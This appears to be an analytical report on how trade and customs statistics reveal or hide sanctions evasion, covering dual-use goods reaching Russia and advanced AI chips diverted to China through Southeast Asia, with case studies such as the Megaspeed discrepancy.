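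The same explanation works less well for Hong Kong. If the import transactions show three to four times the recorded value, removing a 53% price increase still leaves 2 to 2.6 times as much. Some goods are probably missing from the export record, unless Hong Kong's middlemen add far larger margins than other sellers do. However, the price increase means that the value of Russia's total imports could have returned to its pre-war level in 2023 while the quantity remained well below its pre-war level.

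Assigning goods to the wrong country could also create a gap, because some Hong Kong traders probably sell goods that leave from the mainland. In KSE's January 2024 study, sales by Hong Kong companies and dispatches from Hong Kong differed by about $0.7 billion over ten months. If a Hong Kong company sells chips from a warehouse in Shenzhen, Chinese customs may correctly record an export to Russia. An analyst who assigns the Russian import record to Hong Kong, because the seller is based there, would find no matching export in Hong Kong's records. But the same mistake would make China's recorded exports look too high compared with Russian import records. KSE found that they were too low, so the mistake can't easily explain a large shortfall in both places' exports.

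The method of combining the sources also affects the estimate. Suppose a supplier's monthly shipments alternate between $90 million and $110 million, and each arrives a month later. Exporters' records show 90, 110, 90, 110, while importers' records show 110, 90, 110, 90. Both are correct and average $100 million, but taking the higher figure each month gives $110 million, an overestimate of 10%. Adding up each source's figures over whole years before comparing them would remove most of this error.

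A Russian importer that wants to move money abroad can also agree with its supplier on an inflated invoice, which raises the recorded import value without any extra goods. Part of the fall in Hong Kong's recorded exports may be due to late reporting, since Risinger and colleagues listed its data as only partial in July.

Almost all of the possible Chinese gap is in Tier 1 (chips), which is some evidence of real concealment. Late arrivals and clerical errors affect every sort of product, so they would not normally produce a gap concentrated in chips. But the gap could also arise because chips are light enough to send in small parcels that some statistical offices don't count, and because they may pass through more middlemen than bearings do.

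Evidence from outside the trade statistics makes concealment in Hong Kong plausible. StateWatch's *Hong Kong and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), a Ukrainian report that also draws on company registries and legal documents, finds that Russia, Iran and North Korea have all obtained critical goods, including microelectronics and industrial machinery, through Hong Kong. This helps explain why exporters there might hide sales, but it can't confirm a gap of $5–6 billion.

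KSE's estimated decline for 2024 is less reliable than the figure for 2023. Risinger and colleagues say that the Russian transaction records available through unofficial channels have been incomplete since 2023, and Bjoertvedt found that many were missing from May 2024. Every missing entry lowers the estimate, so Russia's imports may have fallen less in 2024 than the combined data suggest, or not at all.

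### Sanctioned codes vanish from Russian data

By 2025 much more was missing from the Russian records. *Covering their trail* (2025), an investigation by the Russian news outlet The Insider, found that about 180 categories of goods had disappeared from the customs data at the end of 2024. They included integrated circuits, routers, video cameras, navigation devices, electric motors, drilling machines and industrial furnaces. All were under EU or US restrictions. Russia had imported $22 billion of sanctioned goods for machine building, electronics and metallurgy in 2024, but the data for 2025 showed no imports in the missing categories.

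The Insider considered whether importers had started using other product codes. It had earlier reported that Shahed drones from Iran entered Russia as "motor boats". To test this, it looked at companies that had imported little except microchips. If such a company had begun declaring its chips as nails, its recorded chip imports would have dropped to zero and its nail imports would have risen by about the same amount. Instead, the companies' total recorded imports collapsed.

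The Insider concluded that the authorities were hiding the trade because the codes disappeared at the same time, the data showed exactly zero for them in 2025, and the specialised importers still appeared to be in business. It found nothing in Russian tax data to suggest that the importers had closed or that their turnover had fallen sharply. It thinks that importers still fill in declarations for these goods, but that the central customs servers no longer save the information. It believes the aim is to protect suppliers from new sanctions.

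The first two observations are strong evidence that somebody removed the entries. A new sanction or a shortage of money would have reduced imports of different goods at different speeds, and a few routers would still have arrived. Importers could have switched to buying through Kazakhstan, since goods from there need no declaration at the Russian border, but they are very unlikely to have done so for 180 categories at once.

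The evidence about the companies is weaker. Russian firms don't have to file their annual accounts until the following spring, so The Insider could not have seen full accounts for 2025 when it published. It is also unclear where the entries disappeared. Customs officials may have stopped saving them, as The Insider believes, or they may have kept a complete database and removed the codes only from the copies that reach outsiders. Researchers abroad would see the same zeros either way, but Russia's own planners and statisticians would lose the data only if officials had stopped saving it, a consequence The Insider emphasises.

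The Insider also reports that Russia imported more than $5.7 billion of sanctioned goods in the first three months of 2025. The value of goods under the missing codes can't have come from a database that shows zero for them. The figure may come from other records, or it may include sanctioned goods outside the 180 categories. It could also be an estimate that assumes trade continued at about the 2024 rate, since a quarter of the 2024 total is $5.5 billion. The figure gives a reasonable idea of how much trade might be involved, but it is not a count of the hidden shipments.

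An analyst who took the new files at face value would conclude that Russia's imports of integrated circuits stopped on 1 January 2025. A regression comparing sanctioned with unsanctioned goods would wrongly show a very large and highly statistically significant effect of sanctions, because the deletions follow the sanctions lists. Studies whose data end in 2023, such as the one by Egorov and colleagues, don't have this problem.

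### Countries that report late or not at all

Partners' export records are also incomplete. The UAE publishes no figures by product, and the series for Kazakhstan and Thailand break off. Risinger and colleagues also list Vietnam, whose data stop in December 2023, though this probably matters less because its CHP sales to Russia had already fallen sharply after the invasion. Taiwan doesn't supply monthly figures to UN Comtrade, so in July the team added data from Taiwanese customs.

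Kazakhstan's data stop in February 2024, two months after the American threat against foreign banks. The United States also warned Central Asian countries. If an analyst entered zeros for the missing months, the threat would seem to have stopped Kazakhstan's sales almost overnight. The threat may have reduced sales, and Risinger and colleagues say that behaviour in Central Asia did change, but the missing months are not evidence that they fell.

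The Kazakh authorities still publish some trade data. Bruegel includes Kazakhstan among the 38 countries in its tracker of Russian trade, which ran to November 2025 when Bruegel updated it in February 2026. Broad figures therefore seem to exist for months in which UN Comtrade lacks detailed product data. They can show whether total trade with Russia collapsed, but not whether sales of specific products such as bearings did.

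An invented example shows how these problems can add up. Three countries each sell Russia the same amount of goods in both years. Country B publishes data for only the first half of the second year, and exporters in country C start declaring two thirds of their sales to Russia as exports to somewhere else.

| | Actual sales, each year | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $60m | $60m | $60m |
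| Country B | $24m | $24m | $12m |
| Country C | $15m | $15m | $5m |
| Total | $99m | $99m | $77m |

Recorded sales fall by 22%, although nothing has changed for Russian buyers. The analyst can correct for country B's missing months by comparing only the months that it reported in both years. The recorded fall is then 11%, from $87 million to $77 million, and all of it comes from false destinations in country C's export records. The analyst would need Russian import records or unexplained increases in C's exports to other countries to find those.

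KSE's method for marking missing data handles late reports but not selective omissions. In KSE's charts of coalition countries' exports, Risinger and colleagues treat a month as missing only if the country reports no exports to any partner. This prevents a late report from looking like a ban. But if a country publishes its trade with everyone except Russia, the rule treats its sales to Russia as zero. A government could therefore hide this trade and appear fully compliant by omitting Russia from its published data.

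KSE puts its coverage of Russia's imports at 97–98%, but its data can cover the countries that supply that share and still miss a large part of the chips. Risinger and colleagues checked the figure against the International Monetary Fund's data on total trade between countries. Those totals include all goods, so even large gaps in the fifty CHP codes would hardly affect the result. The check also can't reveal goods that exporters never recorded as going to Russia, because the totals would omit them too.

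Some of the missing figures will eventually arrive. In KSE's July charts, Russia's CHP imports drop at the end of 2025 because of incomplete reporting, according to the notes. The drop may disappear once the remaining figures are in. Trade inside the EAEU will remain hard to measure even if Kazakhstan catches up on its reporting. The Russian import files omit this trade, so KSE's October estimate could be too low.

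### How a watch list changes declarations

Western governments publish the CHP list so that exporters, banks and customs officers know which goods to check, but traders who supply Russia can read it too. Customs officers are more likely to inspect a shipment under a listed code, and banks are more likely to refuse payment for it. An exporter who still wants to make the sale therefore has a new reason to name another destination, choose a different code or split the order into small parcels.

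Risinger and colleagues note that pressure from the coalition also gives third-country governments an incentive to obscure their countries' sales to Russia. If the EU restricts exports to a country because its recorded sales to Russia have risen sharply, as it did with Kyrgyzstan in April 2026, other governments learn that publishing accurate figures can lead to restrictions.

Trade under the best-known codes may therefore become the least accurately measured. KSE's results fit this, since the possible gap is concentrated in chips and other electronics, but chips are also the easiest goods to carry and conceal. An analyst could separate the two explanations using the dates when codes were added to the list. For example, BIS added some bearings in September 2023. If the gap between Russian import entries and partners' exports widened for those bearings in the following months, but not for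 unlisted bearings, listing would be the likely cause. The same test would be harder for machine tools, which were added in February 2024, when the Russian records were already becoming less complete.

A secret list of watched codes would give traders less reason to change their declarations, but honest exporters could not use it to check their customers. Governments could instead watch additional codes without announcing them. This would help reveal traders who declare goods under a neighbouring code, but not those who declare a false destination for all their goods.

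The problem would grow if rewards depended on recorded trade. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026), a policy brief published in September, proposes that the EU offer China better market access in stages if China verifiably ends support useful to Russia's military. China would face penalties if the support continued. A permanent EU unit would track Chinese exports to Russia and to transshipment hubs, and its published assessments would trigger each step.

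They argue that Europe has considerable leverage because it bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. For the same reason, China would gain a lot by appearing to comply. If the unit relied on Chinese export records, Chinese customs could satisfy it by recording fewer chips as exports to Russia. KSE's estimate suggests that these records may already omit $6–7 billion of chips. Brooks also uses recorded exports to measure China's trade with Russia and its neighbours, so his totals would miss these chips unless exporters had declared them as exports to one of those neighbours.

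The EU unit would therefore need evidence that China doesn't control. Russian import records used to provide it, but the deletions that The Insider describes cover the goods in question. Ukrainian investigators can still examine components from captured or crashed weapons. Finding a chip with a recent production date in a missile proves that chips of that type are reaching Russia, even if customs records don't show it, but doesn't reveal how many arrived or whether the total is rising.

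### How the European Commission uses trade data

The European Court of Auditors' *EU trade sanctions against the Russian Federation* (2026), published in November, audits how the European Commission supports and monitors sanctions on trade in goods other than energy. It covers the period from the invasion of Ukraine to the end of 2025. The auditors reviewed trade figures from the Commission and public sources, and interviewed officials in Brussels and five member states.

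They found that the Commission regularly monitors the sanctions, but several departments collect the data separately. The monitoring concentrates on Russia's economy and on trade flows, and neglects what happens inside the EU. The Commission also has no clearly defined criteria for judging the sanctions' economic impact. Its analysis informs new sanctions packages, but political objectives drive the final decisions.

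Depending on the source, Russia's imports of CHP goods in 2023 were either far below their pre-war level or about equal to it. A target such as "halve Russia's imports of these goods" would therefore mean little unless the Commission also said which records it would use, which years it would compare, and whether it would count dollars or items.

The auditors concluded that sanctions had greatly reduced trade with Russia. According to The Brussels Times' *Too late, too narrow* (2026), trade in both directions fell by 77%, from €253 billion in 2021 to €58 billion in 2025. EU exports fell by less, 66%, from €89.2 billion to €30.4 billion over the same period, according to IntelliNews' *The EU's trade with Russia has inverted*. The 77% figure mostly reflects the fall in Europe's purchases from Russia, so it is a poor measure of how well the EU keeps goods from reaching Russia.

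The auditors reported that trade in selected high-priority goods had risen together on both parts of the route, from the EU to countries such as Armenia, Kazakhstan and Turkey, and from those countries to Russia or Belarus. Simola and Atradius had found the same pattern, which is more persuasive evidence of circumvention for Armenia than for Turkey, which has more industry. The auditors also cite a Commission analysis of external data, which found that European parts were still appearing in recently made Russian missiles and drones.

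Ignoring what happens inside the EU can make enforcement look better than it is. The auditors describe "forum-shopping", in which companies send goods through member states with less demanding customs checks. They found that the Baltic countries require more documents for sanctioned goods than some other members, while Italy and Bulgaria require fewer. If an exporter moves its shipments from Latvia to Bulgaria, Latvia's exports fall and its stricter controls seem to have worked. Only a comparison across all member states would show that the goods had left through Bulgaria instead.

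European trade data also don't show goods that European companies make abroad. The Brussels Times, citing KSE research, reports that subsidiaries of Western companies made 44% of the goods that countries outside the coalition export to Russia. That looks like a misreading of KSE's January 2024 study. In the study, the 44% covers all goods from companies headquartered in the coalition, and the goods those companies made in third countries came to only 23%.

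Mihails Kozlovs, who led the audit, told The Brussels Times that the auditors could not establish from the available data what sanctions would have achieved if every country had fully enforced them. He said the Commission's future monitoring could include such questions, even though they are hard to answer.

The Commission also learns little about what happens to its leads. It received 2,600 reports through its anonymous whistleblowing tool and passed about 10% of them to national authorities or the EU's diplomatic service. Member states don't have to tell the Commission what they did with the reports they receive. The Commission may therefore not find out whether a report about a suspicious exporter led to a conviction or to proof that the goods were legal, or whether its trade data had correctly indicated a violation.

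## AI chips in national trade statistics

Analysts looking for AI chips on their way to China use the same kinds of records as those tracing bearings and machine tools to Russia. But the United States licenses some sales of these chips to China. If a smuggler declares a processor correctly to Chinese customs, the processor counts toward China's import total just as a licensed one does.

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to Quartz (2026), since November 2023 it has also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States, including sales to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the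 rule.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy for Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026) announced that officials would review applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25% tariff. The policy doesn't cover Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

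The latest change, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres, in any country, that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. The January policy covers chips rated below 21,000 units, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*,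 so a data centre would need at least about 570 of them to pass the threshold.

Licensed sales to China began slowly. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, before it stopped shipping them, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

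Those two figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may have delivered chips that it had not yet counted as sales, or the estimate of the stock may be too high. Hong Kong's import records could help settle this, because $15 billion is almost 2% of the city's 2025 imports and would be a much larger share of imports under a single product code.

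A licensed H200 must go from the factory in Taiwan to the US before it goes to China, so Chinese import records should normally list Taiwan as its country of origin and the US as its country of consignment. A chip diverted through Malaysia would have the same origin but a different country of consignment. Import tables sorted by origin would group the two chips together.

### One chip under three codes

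American export controls cover AI chips under control number 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. The customs code also changes when a manufacturer builds a chip into another product, but the new code doesn't show whether that product contains an AI chip.

| Form | HS code | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 8542 31 | Microcontrollers, phone chips |
| Graphics card or accelerator board | 8473 30 | Most other computer parts |
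| AI server | 8471 50 | Ordinary servers and processing units |

Nvidia typically uses the codes for boards and servers, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025).

Suppose a Taiwanese company sends eight accelerator boards, worth $200,000 in total, to a factory in Johor, Malaysia. The factory adds a case, memory and other parts, and exports a finished server for $280,000. Taiwan records an export of computer parts (8473 30). Malaysia records an import of parts and an export of a computer (8471 50). An analyst who follows only 8473 30 will conclude that the chips stayed in Malaysia, while one who follows only 8471 50 will see Malaysia export a server with no matching import.

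The analyst has to follow all three codes and can't rely on Malaysia's re-export figures. Those figures may omit the server if statisticians decide that assembly changed the goods enough to make it a Malaysian product.

Taiwan's International Trade Administration publishes server export data only at the four-digit level, according to TrendForce. Heading 8471 covers cheap laptops and tablets as well as AI servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Six-digit data would at least separate laptops, which fall under 8471 30, from servers.

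### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

In May 2025, several technology news sites reported that in April Malaysia had imported $2.74 billion of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on. The figure came from an X user, @kakashiii111, who had taken it from Taiwanese government data. It therefore recorded Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, not Malaysia's imports.

Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives the earlier monthly figures as $1.12 billion in January, $627 million in February and $1.96 billion in March. The four months total $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. Two other figures for March also circulated, both supposedly for complete computers. The table shows them beside the GPU series. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the published growth rates.

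| Description | March 2023 | March 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "GPUs", from the X post | about $56m | – | $1.96bn |
| "Computing systems", in Tom's Hardware | about $3m | about $401m | $1.87bn |
| "Computer systems", in TrendForce | – | $161m | $2.40bn |
| Computer parts, in TrendForce | $27m | $15m | $61m |

TrendForce places all computer systems under heading 8471, so the second and third rows should be identical, but they differ by more than $500 million in 2025. A wider choice of codes can't explain the gap, because a series that also covered extra products would be larger in both years, and TrendForce's figure is larger in 2025 but smaller in 2024. At least one of the published numbers or growth rates is probably wrong, or the two series define exports differently.

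The codes behind the "GPU" series are also unclear. Adding TrendForce's $61 million of computer parts (heading 8473) to Tom's Hardware's $1.87 billion of computers gives $1.93 billion, close to the $1.96 billion in the X post. But for March 2023, the same sum gives about $30 million, while the X series implies $56 million. The figures show that Taiwan sent Malaysia roughly $2 billion of computer equipment in March 2025, nearly all of it complete machines, and that this was many times more than a year or two earlier. The headings do not establish that all of it was GPUs.

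TrendForce also reports a comparison of the February–April total, $5.33 billion, with the $43 billion of revenue that Nvidia expected for the same quarter. The ratio, about an eighth, isn't Malaysia's share of Nvidia's sales, because a server's export value includes other companies' parts and margins, and because Nvidia assigns revenue by where it bills the customer, regardless of where the goods go.

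### The series in 2026

Taiwan's monthly exports of all goods to Malaysia set an upper limit on its computer exports there after the spring of 2025. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's *Taiwan-ASEAN Trade Statistics October 2025* (2025) and later releases in the series, which use the International Trade Administration's data.

| Month | To Malaysia | To Singapore |
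|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.51 | 3.88 |
| December 2025 | 2.50 | 4.43 |
| January 2026 | 2.71 | 5.89 |
| February 2026 | 2.62 | 3.67 |
| March 2026 | 3.84 | 8.08 |
| April 2026 | 3.83 | 6.10 |
| May 2026 | 3.46 | 9.50 |

In each month from December 2025 to February 2026, Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia were worth less than the $2.74 billion reported for "GPUs" alone in April 2025. If that April figure was right, computer exports must have fallen since then, probably by a lot, because the totals also include chips, machinery and other goods. The totals from March 2026 are high enough that computer exports could have reached a new peak, but they don't show that this happened.

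Singapore's figures rose much more. Taiwan's exports there more than doubled between October 2025 and March 2026. They were higher still in May, although the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's release for that month contains an error. Its total for trade with Singapore repeats the March total and is smaller than the sum of exports and imports. Some buyers may have moved from Malaysia to Singapore, so an analyst who watched only Malaysia could mistake a change of route for a fall in trade.

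Taiwan's total exports to Southeast Asia reached $18.46 billion in October 2026, 84% more than a year before, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). Its exports to China and Hong Kong grew by 43%. Taiwan's chief trade statistician attributed the shift to demand for AI and to companies rearranging their supply chains because of tension between the US and China, but smuggling through Southeast Asia would produce the same shift.

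### Diversion to China or use in Malaysia

One sign of possible diversion is that Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia began to surge in December 2023, shortly after the US tightened its controls on China. In 2025 most buyers in Malaysia did not need an American licence, so a middleman there could order servers that a company in China could not. Singapore was also investigating servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia and were believed to contain banned Nvidia chips. According to TrendForce, investigators suspected the final user was in China.

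But Malaysia's own computer industry was growing over the same period. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains* reports that in 2023 the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production at a plant in Johor that assembles server racks. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new facilities in Johor at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. Microsoft was about to open three data centres in the country, and Alibaba opened its third there in July 2025.

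These factories could have handled the goods. If all $2.74 billion of the April exports had been AI servers worth $180,000 each, the roughly 15,000 servers would have filled about 3,800 racks at four to a rack, which is less than Super Micro's monthly capacity alone. Computer parts were only a small share of the trade, which is evidence against Malaysian factories building servers from imported boards. The factories could still have been assembling racks, since that work can start with complete servers.

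Another possible explanation for the peak in March and April is that lawful buyers in Malaysia wanted their servers before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That would help explain why exports were lower by the winter, though the fall could also be due to Malaysia's own controls, which began in July, or to the completion of a few large data centres.

Chinese companies may be using some servers that never leave Malaysia. The Straits Times (2026), in *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, reports that Chinese companies train AI models on advanced chips in Malaysian and Thai data centres. They connect to the servers remotely, which Tang and Tran call a path of least resistance for companies that can't buy the chips. Remote access creates no second export, so even perfect trade statistics would show only that the servers had arrived.

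### What would separate the two readings

The most useful record would be Malaysia's trade in servers and boards at the six-digit level. If imports under 8471 50 rose by $2 billion and exports under that code did not, the servers probably stayed in Malaysia. If exports rose too, sales to the US would suggest that Malaysian factories were supplying American data centres, while sales to Hong Kong would need further investigation. If Malaysia recorded far fewer imports than Taiwan recorded exports, some of the goods may have passed through in transit or gone elsewhere.

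Malaysian figures for December 2025 allow a rough version of this test. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) reports that exports of electrical and electronic products were RM14.9 billion higher than a year earlier. The US accounted for RM8.6 billion of the increase. Total exports to China fell, though those to Hong Kong rose. This supports the assembly reading, but the electrical and electronic category also includes ordinary chips that Malaysia has long packaged for export.

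Malaysia's re-exports rose by 35% over the same year, to RM38.2 billion (about $9.3 billion). The increase was about $2.4 billion, as much as the highest estimate of Taiwan's computer exports in March. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because re-exports include every kind of product and the bulletin doesn't break down the increase by destination.

Malaysia's imports from Taiwan in December were worth only RM1.1 billion (about $270 million) more than in December 2024, according to Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026). Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia alone had risen by well over $1 billion in the year to March 2025. Both countries' records therefore suggest that the surge had faded by December, but they don't show where the servers from the spring went.

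China's and Hong Kong's import records could help with that. China did not ban imports of Nvidia's servers in 2025, so some importers may have declared them correctly, as dealers in smuggled antiques did in Fisman and Wei's study. An analyst could look for Chinese imports under 8471 50 from Malaysia with a unit value of $100,000 or more, since ordinary servers cost much less. The test will be weaker for 2026 because licensed chips have begun to arrive and Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 give importers a reason to hide unlicensed ones.

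Analysts can check trade statistics against data-centre power use, which doesn't depend on customs forms. An eight-chip Nvidia server of the H200's generation draws about 10 kilowatts, before cooling. The $6.45 billion reported for January to April 2025 would correspond to about 36,000 servers, which would draw about 360 megawatts. If Malaysia's new data centres were drawing much less than this a year later, most of the servers must have left the country or stood idle, unless much of the money was spent on cheaper computers. If the data centres were drawing enough power, the servers could have stayed in Malaysia, but this wouldn't prove that they did.

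### Malaysia's permits and the 72 servers

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. According to TrendForce, the trade ministry said that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving any such chips that are not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Because the rule covers transit, permit records could show lawful movements that are missing from Malaysia's import and re-export statistics.

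National trade statistics would not show a shipment like the one that customs officers found in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur International Airport on 5 June 2026. It contained 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million). Reuters reports that the papers described the servers as "computer components" and gave Malaysia as a transit destination. Initial investigations found that they were to go on to another Asian country. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) adds that they had also come from an Asian country. Customs did not name either country.

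If the servers had left as planned, statisticians might have treated them as goods in transit and left them out of Malaysia's import and re-export totals. If statisticians had counted the servers, they would probably have recorded them as computer parts instead of computers because of the false description. Neither total would have looked odd, because the seized servers were worth less than 0.03% of Malaysia's imports in October 2026. Those imports were worth RM197.4 billion, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026).

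The shipment was still large enough to matter to whoever ordered it. If each server held eight chips, the shipment contained 576. If those chips were at the top of the H200's class, they would just exceed the threshold above which BIS now requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies.

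## AI chip diversion in shipment records and court cases

The papers for the 72 servers seized in Kuala Lumpur described them as "computer components", so a search of shipment records for the names of Nvidia's chips would have missed them. Such searches do find restricted chips when exporters declare them under their real names. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (*Covert Compute*, 2026).

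Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 on average, which is roughly the price of one server with eight processors. At $25,000 per H100, the 2023 price in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, the total would buy about 540 chips.

### Searching for chips by name

C4ADS combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data, and counted only chips named in a document. In earlier work for an August 2024 New York Times article, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The import alone would have looked like an ordinary purchase, but trade records indicated that the same company had sent similar servers to a buyer in Beijing.

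All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) similarly used export records and found six shipments of A100 and H100 processors, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. Some of these may be among C4ADS's 50, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

An exporter in Vietnam might write "H100" on a form for a shipment to China because the ban is American, so there is less reason to hide the chips from Vietnamese customs. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling them isn't illegal within China either.

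Smugglers who ship AI chips from the United States have to lie about where the goods will end up. According to The Wire China, a Houston company called Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024. Each board was designed to connect up to eight Nvidia processors. Hao Global's owner, who later pleaded guilty, told Lenovo that the user was in the United States. A courier flew the boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong.

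After federal agents detained a later load in Atlanta, the group changed its method. Investigators say workers in warehouses around New York covered Nvidia's labels and barcodes with the made-up brand name "SANDKYAN". The group then allegedly declared the goods as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably for shipment on to China. Two other men charged in the case pleaded not guilty.

A search for model names would find none of these "adapters". Unusual prices might reveal them, since the first 60 boards cost $180,000 each, far more than any ordinary adapter, but an exporter who lies about the product can also lie about its value.

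The count also depends on which countries' shipment records researchers can obtain. A shipment that goes directly from Singapore to Hong Kong does not appear in Vietnamese, Indian or Malaysian data. A customs declaration may also give only a server's model number, so researchers need a list of the models that contain restricted chips.

Some errors could make the count too high. A record that names a restricted chip might describe a faulty unit going back for repair, and C4ADS writes only that the chips "likely" reach Chinese users. But the search probably misses far more than these errors add, and C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

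Chinese purchasing contracts provide evidence from the buyer's side. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million) between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were often a small part of large orders for many products.

These contracts name the user, which customs declarations often don't. But they don't show when the chips entered China. For example, a state institute bought four A100s, which its supplier could have imported before the US restricted that model in October 2022. Another published example is a tender that the university had not yet awarded, so it shows what the university wanted to buy but not whether it received anything.

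### Megaspeed's missing processors

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company spun off from the Chinese gaming business 7Road, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, since its founding in 2023. Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI quotes both processor figures. The import count came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data stoking China diversion concerns*.

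The difference is 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports. The reasoning is the same as for a mirror gap, except that an inspector's count replaces the second country's customs record.

However, two customs records describe the same movement, while Megaspeed's figures compare nearly three years of deliveries with the stock at the sites Nvidia inspected. They should agree only if every processor stayed with the company and was at one of those sites. Otherwise, the calculation needs more terms:

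unexplained processors = imports − counted on site − held elsewhere − lawfully sold or moved abroad

If 15,000 processors were in warehouses awaiting installation and 10,000 were in other companies' buildings, 25,000 would remain unexplained, half the published gap.

Some evidence suggests that Megaspeed's group kept chips in other companies' buildings. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL. It is unclear whether Nvidia included that site in its count.

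Timing could explain another part, because the import figure runs to November 2025 and some processors may have arrived after the inspections. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June, so any later deliveries would have come from earlier orders or from another supplier, such as the server maker Aivres. Some servers may also have been counted twice. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries could have recorded it as an import.

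The inventory also has weaknesses. Nvidia did the count itself and had a commercial interest in finding its chips where they were supposed to be. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later admitted to an affair with a former top Megaspeed executive. Both facts are reasons to want an independent count, though neither suggests that the number is wrong. An inspection also establishes only where the chips were that day. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that in other cases smugglers removed processors from servers after inspectors had left.

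Other evidence besides the gap makes diversion to China more plausible. US officials noticed that Megaspeed's imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Crypto News Navigator describes a 2024 investor presentation that placed the company's largest cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs near Shanghai that involved working on restricted Nvidia processors.

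Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws. Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far. Nvidia's published comments on smuggling in general address whether stolen or diverted chips are useful, and don't account for the 50,000 processors. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called diversion "a recipe for failure" because Nvidia doesn't service such systems, which gives buyers a reason to avoid them.

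The US government hasn't publicly accounted for them either. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the Commerce and Justice Departments say their inquiry began in 2024 and has become a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations in server purchases since February 2025.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send them American technology and will probably be refused. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). Days later the Justice Department called Nvidia as a witness, according to Rivera's *El Departamento de Justicia de EEUU citó a Nvidia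 como testigo* (2026).

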